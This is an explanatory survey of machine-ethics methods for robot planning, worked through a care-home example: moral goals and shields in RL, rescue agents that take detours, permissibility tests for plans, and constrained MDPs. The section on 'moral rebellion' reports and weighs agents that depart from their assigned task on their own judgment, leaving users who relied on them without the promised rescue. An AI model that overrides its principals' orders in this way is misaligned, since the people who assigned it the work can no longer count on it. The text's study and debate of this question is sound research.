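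A duty with no deadline is harder still, because no finite record of the robot's behaviour can show a breach. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) gives the example of a person who has fallen into water and can't climb out but is in no danger of drowning. The robot ought to pull her out eventually, but however long it delays, it could still do so later. Computer scientists call a requirement that something eventually happen a *liveness property*. A step-by-step check would never detect a violation, even if the robot never helped her, so the designer has to add a deadline or tell the robot to act as soon as it can.

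### How a fall interrupts the task

Suppose the care robot is restocking towels at 7:44, with medicine to deliver by 8:00, when its sensors detect that a resident has fallen. This triggers the fall rule, and the robot adds a goal to its list, "help called by 7:44:30". It then works out the latest time it can start. The call takes five seconds, but the linen store has no signal and the nearest place with one is 12 seconds away, so the robot must set off by 7:44:13. If it allowed time only for the call, it might wait until 7:44:25 and miss the deadline.

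Waiting has no benefit, so the planner suspends the towel task and puts "drive to the hallway, call" at the front of the list. The prohibitions still apply on the way. If the shortest route to the hallway runs through an occupied bathroom, the filter blocks it and the planner has to find another route.

Once the call has gone through, the robot has fulfilled its duty and can return to its round. It should replan the rest of the round rather than resume where it stopped, because it is now in a different place and has less time. It might then skip the towels and go straight to the resident who is waiting for her medicine.

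### Moral goals and moral constraints

Dargasz's master's thesis at Saarland University builds this difference between goals and filters into a robot trained by reinforcement learning. The robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge over a river. It could knock someone off the bridge by bumping into them, and people can also fall in on their own.

The robot has learned rules that it must not push anyone off the bridge and must rescue anyone in the water as quickly as possible. At each step, a reasoning unit finds the rules that apply. If no available action would satisfy all of them, the unit follows a learned order of priority, or picks at random if it has learned none. When the duty is a *moral constraint*, meaning a limit to respect, the delivery policy stays in control while a shield removes the forbidden actions. A *moral goal* is a duty to bring something about, and for this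 a separate policy trained only for rescues chooses every move until nobody is left in the water.

The rules come from a "moral judge", who watches the robot and reports each violation along with the reason the robot should have acted on. If the robot drives past someone in the water, the judge's feedback adds the rescue rule and ranks it above the rules the robot was following.

Dargasz treats rescue separately, even though "nobody drowns" is also a safety property that a designer could impose as a constraint. His reason is that if the robot weren't there, it couldn't push anyone off the bridge, but people would still drown. Removing a few actions is enough to keep the robot from pushing anyone, while preventing drownings requires it to find and carry out one of the few courses of action that save people. This seems right to me as engineering, whatever one thinks of the related and disputed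 moral claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Dargasz tested the design, but only in simulation on small grids and with a rule-based program in place of a human judge. The robot learned from this program to prioritize rescuing people over not pushing them. In 1,000 runs on a 7×7 grid, the robot delivered the package every time and rescued someone in all 631 runs in which a person was in the water. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of runs in which the two duties conflicted.

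For comparison, Dargasz trained a second robot on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and not pushing. It delivered every package, carried out a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone fell in, and pushed nobody. When someone blocked its way on the bridge, it waited one step for them to move and still reached the person in the water in time. The reason-based robot couldn't wait, because its rule required it to act "as quickly as possible". Any delay counted as a breach, so the rule permitted only the one move that its rescue policy selected.

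The order of priority looks worse when the dangers are uncertain. Dargasz started 1,000 runs from the position in which the duties conflict, with a 50% chance that a collision would knock the person into the river. When a swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed 761 rescues and pushed 456 people in. At 30%, it completed 413 rescues and pushed 450 people in. The robot's reasoning did not include these odds, so it rushed across the bridge in both cases.

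Dargasz suggests splitting the rescue rule in two. The duty to rescue people *before they drown* would rank first, the ban on pushing anyone second, and the duty to rescue people *as quickly as possible* third. The robot could then wait on the bridge when it had time, and would still have a reason to help someone who was stuck but not drowning. Dargasz leaves this version for future work.

The tests also showed that a robot can have the right duty and still carry it out wrongly. The rescue policy received its reward only when nobody remained in the water, so it learned to save the nearest person first, while the judge expected it to save whoever had fallen in first. In one scenario the robot knocked someone into the river on its way to a rescue and then saved that person first. The rescue policy had also partly memorised the map. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fell in, the robot's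 rescues dropped to 99 in 396 runs with someone in the water. Retraining the rescue policy alone fixed this, whereas the comparison robot needed a new reward calculation and complete retraining.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the design to other kinds of AI system, with a chatbot therapist as their main example. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations but leave empirical evaluation to future work.

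### Five agents in a rescue simulation

It is easy to accept that a rescue should interrupt a delivery, as in Dargasz's scenario, but the choice is harder when the assigned task is itself a rescue. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle that a user has sent to a particular victim and that comes across others on the way.

Each scenario was a 20×20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones of 4×4 cells and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle could carry two people. It had to reach each victim within 45 time units, after which that victim could no longer be rescued. It could enter hazard cells, but doing so counted as a norm violation.

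All five agents used the same planner, which breaks a task such as "rescue John" into smaller tasks until it reaches single moves. They differed in their *repair rules*, which change the task list while the vehicle is carrying it out.

The **Amoral** agent has no repair rule. It goes to the assigned victim and ignores both hazards and other victims.

The **Utilitarian** agent looks for extra victims within five cells whenever its next action is a move and it has room on board. It skips victims who are inside a hazard zone, but it will cross hazards to reach others. For each candidate it predicts the state just after the pickup and scores it:

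$$U = 100\cdot\text{rescued} + 50\cdot\text{carrying} - 100\cdot\text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}.$$

If the score is higher than the current one, the agent puts the detour at the front of the list and rebuilds the rest. Suppose an extra victim is four moves away with no hazards in between. The pickup adds 50 to the score and the travel time subtracts 4, so the agent takes the detour. If the assigned victim's deadline would expire during those four moves, the loss of 100 makes the total −54 and the agent keeps its current plan. But if the deadline would expire one move after the pickup, the agent still takes the detour, because its prediction stops at the pickup.

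The **Deontic** agent applies the hazard rule and ignores extra victims. Before each move, it compares the resulting state with the states that other available moves would lead to. If another move avoids a hazard that the planned one would enter, the agent swaps that move and keeps the rest of its planned moves. The check looks only one move ahead, so it can't compare a route through one hazard cell with a route through five.

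The **Utilitarian-Deontic** agent, or UD, takes a detour only if the detour raises the score and respects the hazard rule. The **Dutiful** agent applies the same two conditions and must also be able to reach the assigned victim in time after the detour. It makes at most one extra rescue per mission.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as a violation. The table gives the share of assigned rescues that each agent completed, or a description where the paper's text gives no figure.

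| Agent | Completed, with time penalty | Completed, no time penalty | Hazard violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 | Some |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 0.633 | Most, with the penalty |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 | None |
| UD | Relatively low | 0.507 | None |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 | None |

When hazards carried a time penalty, the agents that avoided them and stuck to their task did better than the Amoral agent, which pursued only the task. The Amoral agent took the shortest route, but a longer route around the hazard zone was often quicker. Crossing four hazard cells adds 20 time units, which is enough to make a 26-move trip miss its deadline.

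Without the penalty, this advantage disappears. The longest possible trip on the grid is 38 moves, so an agent that drives straight through the hazards always arrives within 45. The Deontic agent still failed in 19% of scenarios. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't break these failures down, but hazard zones cover up to 20% of the grid, so many of the lost victims were probably inside zones the agent would not enter. The rule therefore lowers the success rate by roughly the gap between 1.000 and 0.811. It seemed to help in the other condition because the designers had made hazards slow to cross.

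The Dutiful agent rescued more victims than UD despite its extra condition. Without the time penalty, it rescued an average of 1.540 victims per scenario, against 1.361 for UD, which was free to make more detours. With the penalty, it again rescued the most of all five agents. One likely reason is that UD's score includes the immediate gain from a pickup but not later losses, so a condition that accounts for later effects increases total rescues as well as protecting the assigned victim.

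The repair rules refer to victims, vehicle moves and hazard zones, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that any other domain would need its own rules. For a care home, someone would have to decide what counts as an opportunity to help, how far the robot may go out of its way, and which tasks it must still finish on time. The robot would also have to estimate whether it could finish those tasks on time despite people and trolleys in the corridors.

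### When a robot may leave its task

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call a justified departure from an assigned task "moral rebellion". Such a departure can be justified because people give orders without knowing what will happen next. Whoever sent the care robot for towels at 7:40 did not know that a resident would fall at 7:44, and would almost certainly not want the robot to drive round her. The study draws on research on "intelligent disobedience", in which a good assistant likewise serves the purpose of an order when following it to the letter would do harm.

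People rely on the robot to do what they told it to do, so a user who has sent a vehicle to John might not send anyone else. Under the same hazard rule and without the time penalty, UD completed 51% of assigned rescues and the Deontic agent completed 81%. The difference came from detours to other victims, and in each of those cases the user would have been wrong to count on the vehicle.

Approaches also differ on who has the authority to decide that a departure is justified. In the rescue simulation, the programmers decided when they set a death at −100 and a pickup at 50. Dargasz gives the decision to the moral judge, but accepts that not just any person or group should hold that role, and warns against relying on public opinion. Jahn and colleagues would allow the user, an expert committee or an agreed set of principles to fill it. A robot that defers to its user's moral advice will probably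 depart from that user's orders less often than one that answers to a committee.

The Dutiful agent partly addresses the worry about reliance. In these simulations, it completed almost exactly as many assigned rescues as the Deontic agent, which never made a detour, so its extra rescues took practically nothing away from the user. But it does this by refusing every detour that would make it fail its assignment, however much good the detour would do. That is defensible when the assignment is to save someone's life. A care robot following the same rule would leave a resident on the floor if stopping to help made it miss a deadline for delivering towels.

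Dargasz's robot has the opposite fault, because a moral goal always replaces its delivery goal. In one test, the person in the water was in no danger of drowning, and the robot could have delivered its package on the way by taking a slightly longer route. It still took the shortest route to the person.

A care home could avoid both faults by treating emergencies and opportunities differently. The fall rule is a standing instruction from the staff. When the robot drops the towels to call for help, it is following an order that outranks the one about towels, and everyone can know in advance that it will do so. The staff have given no such instruction for opportunities that the robot identifies by its own calculation, such as stopping to pick up a resident's dropped glasses. For these, the Dutiful condition makes sense, and the robot should help if the medicine will still arrive on time. Giving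 the robot more discretion would require evidence about how people cope with a helper that sometimes changes its plans, and neither Dargasz nor Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested their agents with people.

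## Judging a whole plan before it starts

In the rescue simulation, the Utilitarian agent could take a detour that led to its assigned victim's death, because it predicted effects only as far as the pickup. A robot that has its complete plan in advance can follow the predicted effects to the end and judge the result. It can also avoid rejecting an action just because it does temporary harm. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that a robot that judged each action separately by its benefits could never make things worse for a while in order to make them much better later. For example, it could not wake a resident to give her medicine.

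Lindner and colleagues, at the University of Freiburg, turned several ethical principles into exact tests that a program can apply to a complete plan. The tests assume that the robot's model predicts every effect correctly.

### Facts, actions and moral values

In this model, a *fact* gives a value to a variable, such as "Rosa is asleep", and a state contains one fact for every variable. An action has a *precondition*, which must hold before the robot can perform the action, and *effects*, the facts the action makes true. Outside events, such as a train passing, happen at fixed times if their preconditions hold. A plan is valid if the robot can carry out its actions in order and the goal holds at the end.

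The designer also gives every action and every fact a moral value $u$, which is negative for bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. An action's value is independent of the values of its effects, so the designer can mark lying as bad even if all its effects are good.

Suppose two residents, Rosa and Ivan, are asleep in a shared room at 7:50, and Rosa has to take her medicine by 8:00. The robot can ring a bell, which wakes both of them, and then give her the medicine:

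$$\begin{aligned}\text{ring}&=\langle\text{no precondition};\ \text{Rosa awake},\ \text{Ivan awake}\rangle\\ \text{give}&=\langle\text{Rosa awake};\ \text{medicine taken}\rangle\end{aligned}$$

Rosa taking her medicine is worth 10, her missing it is worth −10, and Ivan being awake is worth −2. Everything else, including both actions, is worth 0. The robot could instead lower the bed rail and touch Rosa's arm, which would wake only her. Including the medicine step, that plan has three actions instead of two, so a planner looking for the shortest plan rings the bell.

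### Five tests and two verdicts on the same plan

A plan has actions $a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}$ and a final state $s_n$. It passes the *deontological* test if $u(a_i)\ge 0$ for every action, whatever the consequences. The bell plan passes because neither of its actions is bad in itself.

The *utilitarian* test requires $u(s_n)\ge u(s')$ for every state $s'$ the robot could have reached. The bell plan ends with a utility of 10 − 2 = 8 and the arm plan with 10, so the bell plan fails. If the designer had forgotten to include touching as an action, 8 would have been the best reachable value and the bell plan would have passed.

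A plan passes the *do-no-harm* test if it causes none of the bad facts in $s_n$, meaning that each would still hold at the end no matter which action or actions the robot left out. If leaving out one action makes a later one impossible, the later one is skipped too. Without the bell, Rosa sleeps on, the robot can't give her the medicine, and Ivan stays asleep. The plan therefore fails, because it caused Ivan to wake. Doing nothing always passes, even though Rosa then misses her medicine.

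The *do-no-instrumental-harm* test is meant to be more lenient. It allows harm as a side effect but not as a *means* to the goal. To distinguish them, the program deletes only the bad fact from the effects of the robot's actions and runs the plan again. If any such deletion makes a goal fact false at the end, the harm was a means to it. Rosa still wakes and takes her medicine when "Ivan awake" is deleted from the bell's effects, so the plan passes.

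The *double effect* test follows an old principle about actions with both good and bad results. The test has five conditions: the plan passes the deontological test, at least one goal fact is good, no goal fact is bad, the plan passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test, and $u(s_n)>0$. The bell plan meets all five.

Now suppose Rosa is too deaf to hear the bell, but when Ivan wakes he switches on the light, which wakes her. The robot's two actions, the final state and its value are the same as before. But deleting "Ivan awake" now leaves the light off and Rosa asleep, so the goal fails, which shows that the robot is using Ivan's disturbed sleep to wake Rosa.

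| Test | Rosa hears the bell | Only Ivan hears the bell |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Pass | Pass |
| Utilitarian | Fail | Fail |
| Do-no-harm | Fail | Fail |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Pass | Fail |
| Double effect | Pass | Fail |

Lindner and colleagues also define an *Asimovian* test, which a plan fails if it ends with a harm that another plan would have avoided. This rules out standing by while Rosa misses her medicine, but it may also rule out every available plan. In the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people to one. Either choice leaves a death that the other would have avoided, so no plan passes.

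### What counts as a means, and what counts as harm

An earlier attempt to automate double effect shows why the program has to delete effects and rerun the plan. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the principle in a formal logic and sketched how to apply it to planners. They define one effect as a means to another if some action needs the first and a later action produces the second. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues test this definition on a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers later, so his wish counts as a means to her tea under the definition. But if the program deletes Bob's wish and reruns the plan, Alice still gets her tea, so his wish isn't actually a means to it.

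A program can't always identify a means to a goal by deleting one effect and checking whether the goal is still achieved. If a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object, the person can still see it when the light from either one is deleted. Deleting every occurrence can also fail. If the robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, but deleting only one reverses it. The program therefore has to test every combination of occurrences.

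Lindner and colleagues construct a plan that passes do-no-harm but fails the instrumental version. A similar case can arise in the shared room if only Ivan hears the bell and a fire drill at 8:00 will wake him whatever the robot does. The bell plan then passes do-no-harm, because Ivan ends up awake even without the bell. It fails the instrumental version because the robot used his waking at 7:50 to get Rosa up in time.

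The tests for harm in these definitions check only the final state, so they miss a robot that crosses an occupied bathroom and comes out again. To catch this, the designer has to add a fact that stays true once it becomes true, such as "the robot has entered an occupied bathroom".

The last condition of double effect is also strange, because it uses the total value of the final state rather than the difference the plan makes. If the model contains many good facts unrelated to the plan, almost any plan will meet the condition. In a disaster, the total may stay below zero whatever the robot does, and then even a harmless rescue will fail the condition. Comparing the total with the result of doing nothing would probably be closer to the purpose of the principle.

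### How much work each test takes

Lindner and colleagues also prove how hard each test is in the worst case. The deontological test is easy because it checks each action once. The do-no-harm test is *co-NP-complete*. A set of omissions that avoids the harm is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out such a set without work that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A plan of $n$ actions has $2^n$ subsets. The do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect tests are also co-NP-complete, but they involve subsets of effects rather than actions.

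The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are *PSPACE-complete*, like planning itself, and researchers generally believe this class is harder still. To pass even a short plan, the program must show that no other sequence of actions leads to a better state under the utilitarian test, or to a state without the harm under the Asimovian test.

### From checking a plan to finding one

A test gives a verdict on one plan, and if the plan fails, the robot still has nothing to do. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a master's project at Freiburg, compared ways of searching for a plan that passes do-no-harm. The simplest lets an ordinary search produce plans and checks each one that reaches the goal. The others steer the search away from harm. They use A*, a standard method that always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost, and add a moral term to the estimate:

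$$f = g + w\,m + h$$

Here $g$ is the cost so far, $h$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal, $w$ is a weight, and $m$ is the largest number of bad facts that any one set of omissions would have avoided. The search can't discard a partial plan with $m>0$, because a later action may still undo the harm. Another variant needs less computation because it counts the bad facts present, whoever caused them. Every variant checks the finished plan before accepting it.

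The test problems came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat that the player could run over and a railway track on which a crate would cause a crash. The table gives the number of moves in each plan and how many seconds the search took without an estimate of the distance to the goal.

| Problem | Moves, ordinary plan | Moves, permissible plan | Time, ordinary search | Time, checking finished plans only | Time, steering by bad facts present |
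|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.001 | 0.216 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | 0.001 | 851 | 744 |

The ordinary plans crashed the train in the first problem and killed the cat in the other three. All three variants that calculated $m$ exactly during the search exceeded the one-hour limit on problem 4, and two also exceeded it on problem 3.

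Problem 4 is the same as problem 3, except that a train crash the player can't prevent happens in the first time step. In problem 3 the permissible plan ends with no bad facts, so the checker accepts it at once. In problem 4 the crash is always among the facts, so before accepting the plan the checker has to confirm that none of the plan's $2^{22}$ = 4,194,304 subsets would have avoided the crash. This raises the time from a fifth of a second to about 14 minutes. Rejecting plans is much faster, because the checker tries the empty plan first, and doing nothing would have spared the cat. Simple checking tested 4,674 candidates on problem 4, and only the last one needed the full comparison.

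That is discouraging for a care home, where there is nearly always some harm the robot didn't cause, such as a resident in pain. A designer could probably save much of the work by first removing every harm that no available action can influence.

The verdict can also depend on how the designer writes the actions. In another puzzle, a crate stands on the track from the start, and the player can reach the goal by pushing a different crate and leaving the first one to be hit. Benninger expects this plan to fail the check, because if the player had waited instead of making the first move, the remaining moves would have pushed the first crate off the track. But the planner stored each move with its squares, so the later moves became impossible without the first, and the checker skipped them. Storing moves as plain directions fixed this, but translating the model then took 32.9 seconds instead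 of 0.07. The experiments in the table used the faster version, which has the flaw.

The verdict Benninger expects is questionable too. The player never touched the crate on the track, and the same crash would have happened if the player had done nothing. The do-no-harm test should reject a plan only for harm that the robot causes, but here it rejects one because a garbled version of it would have prevented the crash by luck.

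Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, avoid checking the subsets by rewriting the model so that an ordinary planner returns only permissible plans. For the deontological test, they remove the bad actions. For do-no-harm, they give each bad fact a marker. An action that produces the fact switches the marker on, and an action that removes the fact switches it off. The goal then also requires that no bad fact holds while its marker is on. In the shared room, ringing the bell would switch on the marker for Ivan's waking, so the planner would have to choose the arm plan.

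This works because Krarup and colleagues use a simpler definition, under which a plan causes a harm if the harm holds at the end and is a direct effect of one of the plan's actions. Their model has no outside events, so in their version of the trolley problem the death is an effect of pulling the lever. In Lindner and colleagues' version, the lever moves the points and the tram then kills the person. A robot that leaves a cart where someone will later trip over it causes harm indirectly, as in Lindner and colleagues' version.

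### Ranking plans by the values they satisfy

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, state moral values in *temporal logic*, which describes the whole course of a plan rather than only its end. The operator $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step from now on" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some step". Two of the care robot's rules could read

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\text{inside}\wedge\text{occupied})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{G}(\text{fall}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\text{called}),$$

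that is, never be in an occupied bathroom, and after any fall call for help at some point before the plan ends. The first catches a robot that passes through the bathroom, with no need for a special marker. (Exact deadlines need longer formulas.)

The designer sorts the values into priority levels. To compare two plans, the program works down from the top level until it finds one where the plans satisfy different values. A plan is better if it satisfies every value at that level that the other does, and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value there that the other breaks, the program does not rank them. Another version counts the values each plan satisfies at each level, which treats all values on a level as equally important.

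In one example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The first priority is never to do anything dangerous, and the second is never to annoy anyone. The robot's task goals are to arrive, and to arrive without delay.

Grandi and colleagues use a setting called the degree of morality to place the task goals in this order. If the goals come last, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, staff can move the goals above the value about annoyance, so the robot uses the horn. Near the theatre it still asks, because the value about danger remains first. Grandi and colleagues advise limiting the setting so that nobody can move the goals above safety.

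Comparing two given plans is fast, but deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so a robot may often have to accept the best plan it has found so far. A value in this logic is either satisfied or broken. That suits a rule like "never enter" but not punctuality, because a one-minute delay counts the same as a one-hour delay.

### Explaining the verdict

Because a single level determines which of two plans ranks higher, a robot could explain its choice in a sentence: "I asked because the horn would have annoyed someone." Explanations from the permissibility tests take more work, since a plan can fail for several reasons. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives the simplest case, a plan that fails the deontological test because it contains a lie. If a plan contains two bad actions, either is enough to make it fail, but the robot must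 remove both to repair it. Krarup and colleagues' program reports the full set so the user can see what would need to change.

Their system also answers questions like "why this rather than that?" Suppose Rosa's daughter asks why the robot touched Rosa's arm rather than ringing the bell. The system adds to the model the requirements that the plan include the bell and pass the chosen test, then plans again. No such plan exists under do-no-harm, so the system drops the requirement to pass the test, finds the best-known alternative (ring, then give) and tests it. It can then reply that touching Rosa's arm is permissible because it causes no harm, while ringing the bell is impermissible because it wakes Ivan. The daughter can ask again under another principle.

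Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations in an online study of 300 people and analysed the answers of the 245 who took between 3 and 30 minutes. Each participant read the trolley problem and a robot's verdict on it, with a deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm explanation. Half the versions also explained the verdict on the alternative. Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on a second dilemma, in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

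People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought it more likely that the robot would approve of pushing than did people who had read either of the other explanations. Explaining the alternative as well made no statistically significant difference to these predictions, although two of the comparisons came close to significance ($p$ = 0.07 and 0.065). Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the explanation of the alternative for themselves.

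Every participant in the study received an explanation, so the results show that the content of an explanation matters, but not how much people gain from having one. Each dilemma also involves only one choice. It is still unknown whether people could follow an explanation of a 22-step plan in which the harm depends on a combination of actions.

### When events depart from the plan

The main objection to all of these methods is that they judge a forecast of what will happen. Grandi and colleagues restrict theirs to one agent whose actions have certain and immediate effects in a known, static environment. Lindner and colleagues' model allows outside events, but only at times fixed in advance. In a real care home, Ivan may already be awake, Rosa may refuse her medicine, or a nurse may have given it to her first, and the verdict on the plan would then apply to events that didn't happen.

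The usual remedy is *replanning*. The robot compares the state it observes with the one it predicted, and if they differ, it makes and tests a new plan from where it is. This works well when the forecast was wrong but nothing bad has happened yet. For example, if the nurse has already come, the robot cancels the delivery and never touches the bell.

Replanning can't undo harm, and it comes too late for a robot that already has no permitted action, like the one in the fire escape passage. It can also erase the robot's responsibility for harm it has already caused. Suppose the robot spills a glass of water on its way to Rosa. If it makes a new plan from that moment, the wet floor is part of the initial state. The new plan didn't cause the spill, so it passes the do-no-harm test even if it leaves the floor wet. If the robot had predicted the spill before setting out, the same test would have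 required it to mop up or choose another plan. The temporal values have a similar problem, since a new plan can satisfy "never do anything dangerous" even if the robot did something dangerous a minute ago.

A designer can correct this by keeping a record of the actions already taken and their observed effects, and applying the test to the whole sequence from the original start. The wet floor then counts as the robot's doing until someone has dried it. But each recorded action doubles the number of subsets to check, so the test slows as the record grows. The robot could also prepare for a spill before it happens by assigning probabilities to the outcomes of each action, but it would then need a test for policies instead of plans.

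## Moral constraints under uncertainty and their cost to the task

The care robot has to take a blanket from the hallway to a resident's room. Route A goes through the lounge and takes 2 minutes, with a 0.1 chance that the robot jostles someone. Route B uses the service corridor and takes 5 minutes, with no chance of jostling anyone. A test that relies on a single predicted outcome doesn't work for Route A, which has two possible outcomes, so the designer needs a rule that accounts for the probability of each.

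Suppose route A takes 2 minutes with an expected 0.1 jostles per trip, and route B takes 5 minutes with none. Under a total ban on any chance of jostling, the robot always takes route B. A *tolerance* instead limits the expected number of jostles, say to 0.04 per trip. If the robot takes route A with probability $x$, the expected number is $0.1x$, so $x$ can be at most 0.4. At that limit, the mean trip takes 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 minutes. Under a *penalty*, each jostle counts as $c$ minutes of lost time, so route A counts as $2+0.1c$ minutes and route B as 5. The robot always takes A if $c$ is below 30 and always takes B if $c$ is above 30.

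| Rule | Policy | Mean minutes | Expected jostles per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Always B | 5 | 0 |
| Tolerance of 0.04 | A with probability 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Price under 30 minutes per jostle | Always A | 2 | 0.1 |
| Price over 30 minutes per jostle | Always B | 5 | 0 |

The tolerance implies an exchange rate between time and harm, since raising it by 0.01 saves 0.3 minutes, or 30 minutes per jostle. But it behaves differently from a fixed exchange rate when the task changes, because only the tolerance caps the harm. Suppose a locked door lengthens route B from 5 minutes to 10. A robot that counts each jostle as 40 minutes used to take B, because 5 is less than route A's total of 2 + 4 = 6. Now it takes A every time, and the expected number of jostles in 100 trips rises from 0 to 10. Under the tolerance, the expected number stays at 4, while the mean trip lengthens to 6.8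 minutes and the implied exchange rate rises to 80 minutes per jostle.

### Separating the rule from the task

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), give a general method for computing policies under bans and tolerances. They give two reasons not to write moral rules into the reward. A small change to the reward can cause a large change in behaviour, as when the penalty for a jostle rises from 29 minutes to 31. A single reward also puts the task and the rule on one scale, although there is no agreed way to compare minutes with bruises.

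Their system therefore has separate parts. The *decision-making model*, here an MDP, describes the task and contains nothing moral. The *ethical context* holds whatever information the rule needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The *moral principle* $\rho$ takes a whole policy and classes it as moral or immoral. The computer then solves

$$\text{maximise } V^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi),$$

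where $V^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. Because the principle judges the whole policy, it can take account of later effects that a myopic ethical governor would miss.

A computer can't try every policy, because 100 states and 10 actions already give $10^{100}$ deterministic policies. Svegliato and colleagues use a long-established reformulation whose unknowns are the values of the *occupancy measure* $\mu(s,a)$. This is the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occurrences discounted by $\gamma$ in the same way as rewards. The derivation takes five steps.

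1. Each time the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, it earns $R(s,a)$. The total value is therefore the sum of $\mu(s,a)R(s,a)$ over all states and actions.
2. The counts have to be consistent. The robot can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, so for every state $s'$
$$\sum_{a'}\mu(s',a')=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a),$$
where $d(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$.
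3. No count can be negative.
4. The designer adds the moral principle, written as a condition on the counts.
5. A solver finds the best counts, and the robot's probability of taking $a$ in $s$ is $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the sum of the counts for all actions in $s$.

Every expression in the first three steps is a sum of counts multiplied by fixed numbers. If the moral condition also has that form, the problem is a *linear program*, and standard software reliably finds the best solution. The blanket problem has only two counts, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The program maximises $-2\mu_A-5\mu_B$ subject to $\mu_A+\mu_B=1$ and $0.1\mu_A\le 0.04$, which gives $\mu_A=0.4$ and $\mu_B=0.6$.

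For the fifth step, Svegliato and colleagues also describe a version in which the robot always takes the action with the largest share of the count, which can break the rule. With a tolerance of 0.06, the counts are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the robot would always take A and the expected number of jostles would be 0.1, which exceeds the tolerance. The program also provides no action for states that are unreachable in the model, because every count there is zero. A robot that reaches such a state because the model is wrong needs a fallback action.

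### Three moral constraints

Svegliato and colleagues work out three constraints and name each after an ethical theory that it loosely imitates. They describe all three as simplified.

The first, after divine command theory, uses a set $F$ of forbidden states. For every state $s$, action $a$ and forbidden state $f$,

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a)=0.$$

If an action has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, its count must be zero. When $F$ includes "jostled a resident", this constraint is the total ban, and it rules out route A.

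The second follows the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which can conflict and which no one can always fulfil. Each duty $\delta$ has a penalty $\phi(\delta,s')$ for neglecting it in state $s'$, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\text{ neglected in }s'}\phi(\delta,s')\le\tau.$$

The penalties weigh one duty against another, but they never enter the reward, so no gain on the task can justify more than $\tau$ of neglect. The written principle counts all penalties equally, whereas the occupancy measures discount later ones. At $\gamma=0.99$, a duty neglected at step 100 uses up only about 37% as much of the tolerance as the same neglect at the start. This discrepancy is minor on a short drive but considerable over a robot's working day.

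The third constraint, based on virtue ethics, uses example trajectories from a moral exemplar. The robot may take an action in a state only if some example contains that action in that state. If the nurses always use the service corridor in their recorded rounds, the robot uses it too. The robot has no permitted action in situations that the recordings don't include.

### The price of morality

Svegliato and colleagues measure the price of morality in whichever state the loss is largest, writing $\pi^*_\rho$ for the best moral policy and $\pi^*$ for the best unconstrained one:

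$$\psi=\max_s\left|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)-V^{\pi^*}(s)\right|.$$

From the hallway, the total ban adds 3 minutes (5 − 2) and the tolerance adds 1.8. The earlier paper *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020) demonstrates a simulated library robot with duties to operate quietly and keep its distance from people. The robot takes a longer path, with a loss of 12.7, or 15.2%, on its task.

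The price of morality depends on which actions the designer has put in the model, so a high price may mean that a good action is missing. If the care robot could drive slowly through the lounge in 3 minutes without risk, the ban would delay it by 1 minute instead of 3. Nashed and colleagues make a similar point about a power plant in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*. If the model contains only a low and a high electricity price, customers may pay more than necessary because the software can't choose the normal one.

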